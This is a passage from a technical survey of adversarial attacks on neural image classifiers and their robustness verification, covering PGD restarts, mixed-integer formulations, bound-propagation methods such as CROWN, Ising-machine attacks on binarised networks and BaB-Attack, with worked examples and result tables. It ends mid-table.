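The misses follow from where the gradient leads. If the steps are small, each starting point leads to one local maximum, and the set of starting points that lead to a particular maximum is its basin of attraction. As Tjeng and colleagues put it, PGD succeeds exactly when its starting point lies in the basin of some adversarial example. If these basins fill a share $p$ of the perturbation set, then $k$ independent, uniformly random starts all miss with probability

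$$(1 - p)^k.$$

In the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the basin of the adversarial corner is the 28% of the box where $d < 0$. The rest of the box, including the given input, leads to the opposite corner, where B is only 0.5 and A still has the higher score. A single random start fails 72% of the time, and ten starts all fail about 3.7% of the time. Only 0.2% of the box is misclassified, so following the gradient from a random start succeeds about 144 times as often as guessing a point at random.

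The nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.1875. For $\epsilon$ between 0.1875 and 0.225, only one of the two basins contains misclassified inputs, and a random start succeeds 27% to 30% of the time. Beyond 0.225, the other end of the box is also misclassified, and every random start succeeds. The attack that starts from the given input succeeds only beyond 0.225, so it overstates the minimum distortion by 20%.

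Tjeng and colleagues found the same pattern in their digit classifiers. They sorted the attackable images by minimum distortion, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and recorded how often PGD succeeded from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when this distance was much smaller than $\epsilon$, but its success rate fell steeply as the distance approached $\epsilon$. Networks trained for larger perturbations were also harder to attack at the same minimum distortion.

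More restarts would have found some of the missing examples. How many depends on $p$, the chance that a single random start succeeds, which can't be determined from a failed attack. Mądry and colleagues had restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images without finding an unusually high loss. But if a basin fills one millionth of the perturbation set, 100,000 random starts will all miss it about 90% of the time.

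### Two readings

Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks produce near-optimal adversarial examples. They took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients does much better than PGD, and as justification for training networks on such attacks. Tjeng and colleagues warned, based on their own results, that someone could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the permitted distance. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable.

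The two results are compatible because one study measured distances and the other counted images at a fixed limit. An attack that typically overshoots by 12% estimates the average minimum distortion well. But the same attack will fail on an image whose nearest adversarial example lies only 5% inside the limit, and that image is then counted as robust. The size of this error depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the limit. Neither study refutes the conjecture about gradient attacks, because neither compared PGD with a stronger gradient attack.

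All of these figures are for small networks and attacks from 2016 and 2017, and the analysis of PGD's success rate used a single random start. Attacks published since 2020 combine several losses and many restarts, so they would probably miss fewer of these images.

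## Stronger formulations and solvers built for neural networks, 2018 to 2026

No linear constraints can describe a ReLU more tightly than the big-M encoding if the ReLU's input is a single number with a known range. In a network, that number is a weighted sum of many others, and the encoding uses only the total. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show what this loses with a ReLU that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

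$$y = \max(0,\; v_1 + v_2 - 1.5).$$

At $v = (1, 0)$ the sum is −0.5, so the output is 0. But the big-M constraints use the sum's bounds over the whole box, −1.5 and 0.5, and their relaxation allows $y = 0.25$ when the binary variable $a$ is set to one half. The tightest convex relaxation allows only 0, because $(1, 0)$ is a corner of the box and so is not a weighted average of other permitted inputs.

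The relaxation's error can grow without limit. For example, suppose a ReLU sums 784 inputs that can each range from −1 to 1. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 392.

### One inequality for every subset of inputs

Anderson and colleagues remove this slack with inequalities that treat the inputs separately. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of input $i$ to the sum (its weight times its value), let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the bounds on that contribution, and let $b$ be the bias. For every subset $I$ of the inputs,

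$$y \;\leq\; \sum_{i \in I} \big(c_i - l_i(1 - a)\big) + \Big(b + \sum_{i \notin I} u_i\Big)\, a.$$

Each of these inequalities holds for the actual ReLU. If $a = 1$, the output is $b + \sum_i c_i$, and the right-hand side is the same sum with some contributions replaced by their upper bounds. If $a = 0$, the output is 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of terms $c_i - l_i$, none of which is negative. The two upper big-M constraints are the special cases in which $I$ contains every input or none.

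Together with $y \geq 0$ and the ReLU's other lower bound, the family gives the tightest relaxation of one ReLU over a box of inputs, and none of the inequalities is redundant. But a ReLU with 784 inputs has $2^{784}$ of these inequalities, or about $10^{236}$, so no program can list them all.

The most violated inequality is easy to find. Each input adds $c_i - l_i(1-a)$ to the right-hand side if it belongs to $I$, and $u_i a$ if it doesn't. Choosing the smaller term for each input gives the tightest limit on $y$, and this takes one comparison per input.

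At the fractional point above, $a = 0.5$. The first input offers 1 or 0.5, so it stays out of $I$. The second offers 0 or 0.5, so it goes in. The resulting inequality is

$$y \leq v_2 - 0.5a,$$

which limits $y$ to −0.25 and so excludes the point with $y = 0.25$. Adding it to the big-M constraint $y \leq 0.5a$ gives $y \leq v_2/2$. When $v_2$ is 0, the relaxation now allows only the correct output.

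Such an inequality, which every true solution satisfies but the current fractional one violates, is called a cutting plane or cut. The solver starts from the ordinary big-M program, solves its relaxation, adds the inequalities that the solution violates, and solves again.

Anderson and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs and 97.2% accuracy. For each of 100 images, they picked a wrong digit at random and used the solver to maximize that digit's margin when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. They repeated the test on a second network with the same layout, trained with a penalty on large weights. Gurobi ran on a single thread for at most 30 minutes. The times are geometric means, adjusted to give very short runs less influence.

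| Formulation | Ordinary network | Network with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the subset cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Separate copy of the inputs for each ReLU | 890 s | 1,120 s |

On the ordinary network, the plain big-M program failed to finish for 79 of the 100 images, and without any cuts it finished for none. On the second network, the solver finished every problem within two minutes with the subset cuts. The weight penalty had raised the share of provably stable ReLUs from 28% to 73%, so the cuts and the easier network both contributed to the nine-second average.

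The formulation in the last row is just as tight for each ReLU and needs no cuts, but it gives every ReLU its own copy of all its inputs. A layer of 100 ReLUs connected to 784 pixels therefore adds 78,400 variables. On the second network, these extra variables made the formulation slower than plain big-M.

The same work covers the maximum of several linear functions, which appears in max-pooling. Even its basic big-M formulation can be much tighter than that of Tjeng and colleagues, because it bounds the difference between two functions directly instead of bounding each function separately.

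### Grouping the inputs

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) propose formulations between the small, loose program and the large, tight one. They divide a ReLU's inputs into $N$ groups and treat each group's total contribution as a single input. One group gives the big-M encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation. The program needs only one extra variable per group, and splitting a group always tightens the relaxation.

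How much grouping tightens the relaxation depends on which inputs are grouped together. For example, a neuron with four inputs between −1 and 1, all with weight 1, and no bias outputs 0 at the point $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, but the big-M relaxation allows values up to 2. Grouping the first input with the third and the second with the fourth gives totals of 2 and −2, which are at the ends of their ranges, so the relaxation allows only 0. Grouping the first with the second and the third with the fourth makes both totals 0, and the relaxation still allows values up to 2.

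Nobody knows in advance which points the solver will visit, so Tsay and colleagues group inputs with weights of similar size. If a weight of 1 shared a group with a weight of 100, a limit on the group's total would hardly restrict the input with the smaller weight.

Grouping can also account for dependencies between the inputs in a group, unlike the full family of subset inequalities, which assumes that every input can vary independently. To capture these dependencies, linear programs compute the range of each group's total, which requires solving at least two linear programs per group.

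Tsay and colleagues compared their formulations with big-M on three tasks: finding the worst adversarial example, deciding whether one exists, and finding the smallest $L_1$ distortion. Their formulations solved 25% more problems within an hour and were 2.2 times faster on average on the solved problems.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Incomplete verifiers skip the search and rely on a relaxation alone. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large class of these verifiers can do no better than the linear program that replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. This class includes methods that work on the dual problem, in which multipliers take the place of constraints.

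They then computed this best possible bound for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The bound was only slightly better than the one from a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that needs much less computation. The distance at which PGD found an adversarial example was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the distance up to which the relaxation could prove robustness.

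Some of that gap comes from PGD, but in the small networks that Carlini and colleagues checked, attacks found distortions only about 12% larger than the minimum on average. If larger networks are similar, most of the gap comes from the relaxation.

The barrier applies to relaxations that use only a ReLU's total input. The subset inequalities avoid it because they use the separate inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used this idea to build a fast verifier that needed no LP solver and proved more than the best possible triangle-based method could.

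Even a perfect relaxation of every single ReLU leaves some slack, as the one-input toy classifier shows. Its margin on the interval from −3 to 3 is

$$m(x) = h_1 + 5h_2 - 10h_3 - 4.5,$$

with $h_1 = \max(0, x+1)$, $h_2 = \max(0, -x-1)$ and $h_3 = \max(0, -x-2)$. Each ReLU has only one input, so the subset inequalities add nothing to big-M, and the relaxed maximum stays at 4.5, well above the true 0.5. The slack comes from relaxing the three ReLUs independently of each other.

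### Bounds without a linear-programming solver

Branching can close this gap, but general solvers are slow at it because they solve a linear program for each case, mostly on ordinary processors. They usually use the simplex method, which moves from one corner of the feasible region to the next. Each step depends on the one before, so the method gains little from a graphics processor, which is fast at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A general solver also receives the network as a plain list of variables and inequalities, without the layer structure that makes possible a kind of bound that takes less computation.

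That cheaper bound comes from bound propagation. The best-known versions are CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), which, as Salman and colleagues explain, keep just one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU. The line above is the top edge of the triangle. The line below is

$$h \geq \alpha\, p, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1,$$

where $p$ is the ReLU's input and $h$ its output.

To find an upper bound on a margin, the method starts at the last layer, where the margin is a linear function of the hidden units. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, which gives a linear function of the previous layer. Repeating this layer by layer gives a linear function of the pixels, and interval arithmetic gives its exact maximum over a box.

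In the one-input classifier, the upper lines are $h_1 \leq \tfrac{2}{3}(x+3)$ and $h_2 \leq \tfrac{1}{3}(3-x)$. Only $h_3$ has a negative coefficient, so it is the only unit that needs a lower line. Substituting all three gives

$$m(x) \leq (10\alpha - 1)\,x + 2.5 + 20\alpha.$$

The highest value between −3 and 3 is 5.5 with $\alpha = 0$ and 49.5 with $\alpha = 1$. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.1$, gives 4.5, which equals the value of the LP relaxation.

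CROWN sets each $\alpha$ by a simple rule, which here chooses 0. Its successor alpha-CROWN improves the values by gradient descent. A poor choice of $\alpha$ makes the bound looser but never wrong, so alpha-CROWN can stop at any time and still give a valid bound.

For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, one pass from the output back to the pixels takes about 90,000 multiplications. Finding the ranges of the hidden units requires additional passes, but all of this is matrix arithmetic, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once.

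### Branching decisions as multipliers

When branch and bound fixes a ReLU as on, a linear program gains the constraint that the ReLU's input is at least zero. CROWN cannot use this constraint, because its final step covers every input in the box, including inputs that violate it.

Fixing $h_1$ as on in the one-input classifier replaces it with $x + 1$, and the bound becomes

$$m(x) \leq \big(10\alpha - \tfrac{2}{3}\big)\,x + 1.5 + 20\alpha.$$

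The best $\alpha$ gives 2.83. But this maximum covers the whole interval from −3 to 3, including the inputs below −1 for which $h_1$ is off.

The 2021 method beta-CROWN adds the missing condition with a multiplier $\beta \geq 0$. Everywhere in this branch $x + 1 \geq 0$, so adding $\beta(x+1)$ to the right-hand side cannot make the bound invalid there. Outside the branch, the extra term is negative and pulls the bound down. The new bound is

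$$m(x) \leq \big(10\alpha - \tfrac{2}{3} + \beta\big)\,x + 1.5 + 20\alpha + \beta.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = \tfrac{2}{3}$, the coefficient of $x$ is zero and the bound falls to 2.17. A linear program with the constraint $x \geq -1$ gives the same bound. Recomputing the ranges of the other two ReLUs within the branch lowers the bound further to −0.5, which is the exact value.

With a single input, shortening the interval would have had the same effect as the multiplier. In a deep network, however, a branching decision restricts a hidden unit, and the images that satisfy the restriction do not form a box.

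Beta-CROWN gives every split ReLU its own $\beta$ and adjusts all the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values together by gradient steps. For a given set of unit ranges, the resulting bound can approach the LP bound but cannot be tighter. Beta-CROWN is faster than an LP solver because a graphics processor can improve the bounds of many branches in parallel.

### Cutting planes return

Beta-CROWN did not use cuts, which had made a large difference in Anderson and colleagues' test. GCP-CROWN (2022) adds them by giving a multiplier to any valid linear inequality, including those that involve several units.

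The one-input classifier has a useful one. The inputs of the second and third ReLUs always differ by 1, so their outputs can differ by at most 1:

$$h_2 - h_3 \leq 1.$$

The relaxed solution at $x = -2$ violates this, because it has $h_2 = \tfrac{5}{3}$ and $h_3 = 0$. Adding $\gamma(1 - h_2 + h_3)$ to the margin, with $\gamma = 3$ and $\alpha = 0$, gives $m(x) \leq 2.5$ for every $x$ in the interval. This lowers the bound from 4.5 without branching, which no relaxation that treats the ReLUs separately could do.

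Good cuts are hard to find in a real network. GCP-CROWN takes them from a general MIP solver working on the full program. The solver may find useful cuts even when it is far too slow to finish.

BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its cuts from branches that the verifier has already ruled out. Suppose it has proved that no adversarial example exists with the first and second ReLUs on and the third off. Any adversarial example must then satisfy

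$$a_1 + a_2 + (1 - a_3) \leq 2.$$

This cut alone does not help elsewhere in the search tree, because every other branch already differs in at least one of the three decisions. BICCOS therefore checks whether the proof still works with fewer decisions. If the third was unnecessary, the cut becomes $a_1 + a_2 \leq 1$, which can also rule out cases in branches that have not yet split on these two units. The method solved benchmarks that were too large for earlier verifiers that used cutting planes.

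### Joint bounds for a few units

The inequality $h_2 - h_3 \leq 1$ is an example of a multi-neuron relaxation, a linear bound on several ReLUs together. Shmuel and Katz (2026) point out in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that finding such bounds for every unit takes a lot of computation and that methods that solve MILPs to find them may not scale. Methods that learn from finished branches cannot tighten the bounds before branching starts.

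They compute joint bounds for only two or three units, all from the same layer. They choose the units with a score adapted from branching rules, which already identify units whose separate bounds are too loose. A pattern that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each unit determines the form of a joint bound. Two units allow 4 useful patterns, three allow 20 and four allow 72, so they stop at three.

For each pattern, the method computes a limit for every on/off combination of the chosen units and keeps the loosest, which holds in all cases. Linear programs then use these joint bounds to tighten the ranges of the other units. In a small worked example, DeepPoly bounds a network's output between −0.15 and 40.1, which is slightly too loose to prove that the output is never negative. Eight joint bounds on two ReLUs narrow the range to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proves it without branching.

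Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, as a first step before its usual search. They ran 344 robustness queries on small digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours each:

| Networks | Queries | Marabou alone | With joint bounds for a few units | With joint bounds for nearly all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
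| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum units | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two networks with smooth units | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

(A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so it is still piecewise linear.)

The total number of solved queries rose by 49%, but 65 of the 99 additional queries came from one network, which has eight layers of 100 units. On the other piecewise-linear networks, the method solved only six more. Computing joint bounds for nearly all units left so little time for the search that Marabou solved fewer than half as many queries as it did alone. The baseline was Marabou with its default bounds, so the results don't show how the method compares with a MIP solver or the CROWN family.

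### A language model that rewrites the program

General MIP solvers remain useful for finding the nearest adversarial example, but their speed still depends on the formulation. FormuEvo, by Yuan and colleagues, uses a language model to write it. The system keeps a population of eight formulations, each written as Gurobi code. In every round, the model combines or modifies the better ones, and the system runs the results on 100 small problems and rejects any formulation that returns a wrong optimum. Given a second prompt, the model interprets the solver's statistics, such as the gap left by the first relaxation or the number of cases explored, and suggests changes. After five rounds, the system selects the fastest formulation.

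For the minimum $L_1$ distortion to a chosen wrong label, the search used networks with layers of 20, 80 and 10 units. The final test used 100 problems on networks with layers of 40, 160 and 20, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Formulation | Mean time | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5 s | 71 |
| EvoCut, a language model that only adds constraints | 67.6 s | 73 |
| FormuEvo | 21.4 s | 86 |

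Unlike the standard program, the winning one splits each input's change into an increase and a decrease, each with its own limit, and gives every ReLU separate lower and upper bounds instead of a single symmetric $M$.

Tjeng and Tedrake used separate bounds in 2017, and the big-M formulation that Anderson and colleagues set out to improve has them too. The "standard" formulation in this comparison is therefore weaker than what specialists had been using for years. The threefold speed-up shows that a language model can recover a known improvement from solver feedback, but not that FormuEvo beats the specialists' best programs. The winning program contains no subset inequalities, groups or joint bounds.

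Anderson and colleagues' results had suggested that a tighter program can be slower, and the other problems in the study support this. For the travelling salesman problem, the formulation with the tightest known relaxation solved none of the 100 hardest instances in ten minutes, while a much simpler one solved all of them. The best formulation also depends on the solver. On the hardest scheduling problems, the open-source solver SCIP solved 47 of 100 with the formulation evolved for Gurobi and 94 with one evolved for SCIP.

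## Searching activation patterns where gradient attacks fail, 2018 to 2026

Finding an adversarial example doesn't require a proof about every other input, so the search can skip most of the branch-and-bound tree, provided it reaches an activation pattern that contains a misclassified input. Since 2018, several groups have used this idea to build attacks that search over which units are on or off and use a linear program to find the pixel values.

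The search runs the network on any permitted input, records the activation pattern, and solves a linear program for the highest margin within that pattern. If the margin is negative, it changes the pattern and solves again. In the worked network at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the given input has the first ReLU on and the second off. The linear program for this pattern returns $(0.8, 0.3)$ with a margin of −0.05, the same point where PGD gets stuck. Switching both ReLUs gives a second linear program, whose solution is the adversarial example at $(0.4, 0.7)$. This switch doesn't depend on the gradient at the starting point, which points the wrong way.

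The difficulty is choosing which activation patterns to try, because there can be far too many to test and many match no input. An attack therefore has to take its patterns from real inputs, or fix some units as on or off and let a solver work out the rest.

### Binarised networks

Searching activation patterns is most clearly justified for binarised neural networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1. These networks take little memory and suit phones and other cheap hardware. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if its input is at least zero and −1 otherwise. A slight change to a pixel therefore doesn't affect the output unless it flips a unit, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

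Gradient attacks get around this by replacing each step with a ramp that equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. This gives a usable gradient, but for a different network. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, varied one input of a network with three layers of 30 units and plotted its outputs with steps and with ramps. The curves differed so much that the ramp's gradient was a poor guide to the real network. Earlier experiments had found binarised networks more robust to gradient attacks than ordinary ones, and Khalil and colleagues took this as a reason to look for stronger attacks.

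Their first attack is a mixed-integer program. If a unit's input $p$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, two inequalities describe the unit:

$$p \leq u\,a, \qquad p \geq l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\},$$

and its output is $2a - 1$. At $p = 0$ the inequalities allow both states. That was harmless for a ReLU, which outputs zero either way, but here one state gives −1 and the other gives 1, while the real unit always outputs 1. Any solution needs a check on the real network.

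The solver maximised the margin of the label with the second-highest score. For a network with two layers of 100 units, at $\epsilon = 0.01$, it solved every test image to optimality in 27 seconds on average. Doubling the width raised the average to 777 seconds, and with larger networks and perturbations most runs reached the time limit.

The second attack, IProp, breaks the program into layers and works backwards:

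1. Work out the ideal state of each unit in the last hidden layer. A unit should be on if its weight to the target label is 1 and its weight to the original label is −1, and off if the weights are the other way round. If they are equal, its state makes no difference.
2. Keep the units that are already in their ideal state, and add a few randomly chosen others as targets.
3. Use a small integer program to find outputs of the previous layer that meet as many targets as possible. These outputs become the targets for the layer before, and so on back to the first hidden layer.
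4. Find a permitted change to the pixels that meets as many of the first layer's targets as possible.
5. Run the changed image through the real network and keep it if the margin has risen.

IProp sets new targets for only some of a layer's units at a time, because a small change to the pixels can't flip enough units to reach every ideal state at once. It starts with 5% of the layer's units and halves the number after five rounds without progress. If several solutions meet the same number of targets, it picks the one closest to the current state, which earlier layers can probably reach more easily.

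Each program covers only one layer, and the solver usually finishes it within seconds, even with 500 units. But because IProp solves the layers separately, step 3 can target outputs that no permitted image produces. IProp can also stop at a local optimum, so its failure to find an adversarial image doesn't prove that none exists.

Khalil and colleagues compared the methods on eight network layouts, using 100 images of digits and 100 of clothing. IProp produced the target label more often than iterated FGSM, a close relative of PGD, for nearly every layout and perturbation size. On small networks it came close to the solver's optimum. FGSM improved little after the first 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding better inputs. IProp succeeded more often when it started from the result of five seconds of FGSM, so the ramp's gradient was still useful for finding a starting point. The paper gives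 a limit of three minutes for all methods in one place and 1,800 seconds for the full program in another, so the solver may have had ten times as long as the other methods. The comparison also includes only one gradient attack.

### Handing the pattern search to an Ising machine

An Ising machine searches for low-energy states of many interacting binary variables. It can search for an attack on a network only if the problem is written as a quadratic function of binary variables, with no separate constraints. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026) wrote the attack on a binarised network in this form, using black-and-white images in which a perturbation flips pixels.

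Each constraint becomes a penalty. Take a unit that outputs 1 when at least two of its three binary inputs $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are 1. With $y$ as the output and $r$ as a spare bit, the unit satisfies

$$q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = 2y + r.$$

The squared difference between the two sides is zero only if $y$ is correct. The machine minimises the number of flipped pixels plus the sum of these penalties.

Singh and colleagues give every penalty a weight of 1, so the unchanged image may have the lowest energy. It breaks only the condition that the label must change, which can add as little as 1 to the energy, while an adversarial example with five flipped pixels adds 5. They report that the lowest-energy solutions in their tests satisfied all the constraints, but only larger weights would guarantee this.

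For a comparison on hardware they used a two-label network with three hidden layers, three hidden units and up to 15 flipped pixels:

| Method | Constraints satisfied (of 1,273) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,273 | 61.4 s |
| Simulated annealing on a processor | 1,273 | 3.6 s |
| Fujitsu's Digital Annealer | 1,273 | 0.4 s |
| D-Wave's quantum annealer | 356 | 0.7 s |

The study gave Gurobi the same penalty function as the annealers, not a mixed-integer linear program with separate constraints, so Gurobi's time does not show how the usual encoding would have performed. The test also included no gradient attack. The network is small enough to check exhaustively, because its first hidden layer has at most three units, and that layer's states, at most eight, determine everything after it. The study's ten-label networks have seven hidden units, which gives 128 states.

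In a follow-up, *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that a solution satisfy every constraint. An attacker needs only the flipped pixels from a solution, so the team applies them to the image and runs the network. Many solutions that violated constraints still changed the label.

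Low-energy solutions often failed to change the label. In simulations of a chip that computes inside its own memory, at least 1,998 of 2,000 solutions had nearly minimal energy in all six test cases, but the number that changed the label ranged from 53 to 1,510. Ordinary simulated annealing produced more successful attacks in four of the six cases. Attacks on the largest networks could flip up to 256 of 784 pixels, about a third of the image, and without a comparison against random flips it is hard to tell how much the search contributed. The claimed 178-fold speed-up is a projection from an earlier chip.

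An Ising machine can't verify a ReLU network alone because the pixels stay continuous. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines it with a linear program. The Ising machine generates a complete activation pattern, and the linear program either finds the worst margin for that pattern or shows that no input has it. If no input has it, the method looks for a small group of units whose states already conflict and rules out every pattern containing that conflict.

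In the one-input toy classifier, for example, the first ReLU is on only if $x \geq -1$ and the third only if $x \leq -2$, so no input turns on both, whether or not the second is on. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, implies that once the earlier layers are fixed, a contradiction within a layer never needs more than $n + 1$ units, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is a strong guarantee for a network with a few inputs, but for a 784-pixel digit image it allows groups of up to 785 units.

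Li and colleagues report that these shorter contradictions made the method up to 13.4 times faster than standard versions of the same decomposition. They also reduce the number of binary variables from two per ReLU to one, the same number the big-M encoding has used since 2017.

### Walking through linear regions

A ReLU network offers more information about each pattern than a binarised one, because distances within a pattern are easy to calculate. Suppose a unit's input is $v \cdot x + c$ throughout the current pattern. The smallest $L_\infty$ change that brings this input to zero is

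$$\frac{|v \cdot x + c|}{\sum_i |v_i|},$$

if one ignores the limits on pixel values. The smallest of these numbers over all units is the distance to the edge of the linear region. The same formula, applied to the difference between two logits, gives the distance to a change of label if the current linear function held everywhere.

In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) compare the distance to the edge of the linear region with the distance to the change of label. If the change of label comes first, its distance is the exact minimum distortion, and no search is necessary. If the edge comes first, there is no adversarial example before it, but there may be one at any distance beyond it. In the worked network, the edge is at $0.1/2 = 0.05$ and the apparent change of label is at $0.45/2 = 0.225$, so the calculation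 proves only that there is no adversarial example within 0.05. The closest one is in the other region, at a distance of 0.1875. Ordinary training produces small regions, so the edge usually comes first. After training networks to have larger regions, they could read off the exact minimum distortion for as many as 99% of the test images, depending on the dataset.

For networks already in use, the attack has to visit other regions. Croce and Hein (2018) proposed an attack that does this in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. It found closer adversarial examples than Carlini and Wagner's attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended it from networks with about 10,000 units to networks with 2.9 million in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*.

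Their attack starts from a training image with a different label and moves it in a straight line towards the original until the label is about to change back. It then picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far, favouring points closer to the original image, and computes its activation pattern. If the pattern is new, the attack looks for the adversarial example nearest to the original among inputs with that pattern, which is a quadratic program for $L_2$ distance. A closer example replaces the old one, and the search continues from there for 400 or 500 rounds.

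Most of the speed comes from solving the quadratic program on a graphics processor without writing out the region's inequalities. The solver works on the dual problem, which gives a rising lower bound on the distance. Once the bound exceeds the best distance known, the attack abandons the region, much as branch and bound discards a case.

The largest improvement was on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on $L_\infty$ PGD examples. The table shows the share of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly after each attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower number.

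| $L_2$ limit | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

At a limit of 2, PGD missed more than half of the attackable images despite 10,000 starts per image. Anyone relying on PGD would have believed this network had substantial $L_2$ robustness.

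This was an extreme case, because training against $L_\infty$ perturbations seems to make a network especially hard to attack with $L_2$ gradient methods. On colour images, Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly better on average than the linear-region attack. On the network with 2.9 million units, the linear-region attack and PGD with 1,000 starts stayed within about three percentage points of each other. The linear-region attack was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 colour images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 18 hours per perturbation limit for PGD with 10,000 starts. Like the gradient attacks, the linear-region attack can't prove that no closer adversarial example exists.

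### Gradient attacks improve too

PGD in these comparisons climbed the cross-entropy loss from uniformly random starting points. Later gradient attacks changed both the objective and the starts.

Multi-target PGD runs separately for each wrong label and maximizes that label's margin instead of the loss. Another variant, output-diversified sampling, picks a random direction in logit space and moves the starting point so that the logits change in that direction. This gives more varied starting points than random changes to individual pixels, which often barely change the logits.

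AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these maximizes a ratio of logit differences that is unaffected by rescaling the logits, so large logits can't flatten its gradient as they can with cross-entropy. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest point on the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches of the image without using gradients and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

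More restarts also help, but if a basin of attraction fills 0.1% of the perturbation set, there is a 61% chance that 500 uniformly random starts all miss it.

A good attack can also shrink an exact search for the minimum distortion. The bounds on the units only have to hold up to the distance of the example PGD found, so fewer ReLUs are unstable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, report speed-ups of up to 69 times over other exact tools with this method. By default, however, their program only tests whether the label with the second-highest score can win, so another label could still win even if the program finds no solution.

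### BaB-Attack: searching from both ends of the tree

Even the improved gradient attacks leave hard instances, which are inputs that the attacks fail to break and a verifier fails to prove robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed BaB-Attack for these instances in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. BaB-Attack searches the branch-and-bound tree down from the root on a GPU while also searching up from promising complete activation patterns on CPU cores.

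The downward part is a beam search. It splits on eight ReLUs at once, which gives 256 cases, and uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound $U$ on the margin in each. If $U$ is negative, the case contains no adversarial example and the search discards it. The search then randomly samples a limited number of the remaining cases with probabilities proportional to $e^{0.1U}$, so a case whose bound is 10 higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be kept. It splits the sampled cases on eight more ReLUs and repeats.

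A verifier also works on the cases with the highest bounds, but it must eventually deal with every case, so its tree tends to be wide and shallow. Beam search gets deep quickly because it abandons most cases. Some of the abandoned cases may contain adversarial examples, so a failed search does not prove that none exist. Zhang and colleagues note that backtracking would make the method complete, but would often take too much time and memory to be feasible.

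The beam search can stop before it reaches the bottom of the tree. Once enough ReLUs are fixed, it passes the remaining problem to Gurobi as a small mixed-integer program, with a time limit of 30 seconds to six minutes depending on the network.

Both parts share a pool of near misses, inputs that the network still classifies correctly but with a margin just below zero. PGD supplies the first ones, and the search adds better ones as it finds them. Their activation patterns guide the search in two ways. If the pool holds 50 inputs and a ReLU is on for all of them, it is probably on for an adversarial example too, so the downward search fixes it as on. Solver developers call this diving. If another ReLU is on for 30 inputs and off for 20, its best state is less clear.

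The upward search starts from a near miss and frees those unclear units, the ReLUs whose states differ across the pool. It keeps the rest fixed and uses Gurobi to find the highest margin. This large neighbourhood search can change many units together, while small gradient steps from the same input would stay at the local optimum. If the result is still classified correctly, it joins the pool, and the next round can use it.

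In the experiments, diving fixed only the units on which every near miss agreed, and the neighbourhood search apparently freed all the others. If so, both methods fix the same units, and diving then adds the choices made by the beam. Diving can fail if all the near misses share a unit state that no adversarial example has.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how many hard instances each version could break on two digit classifiers:

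| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
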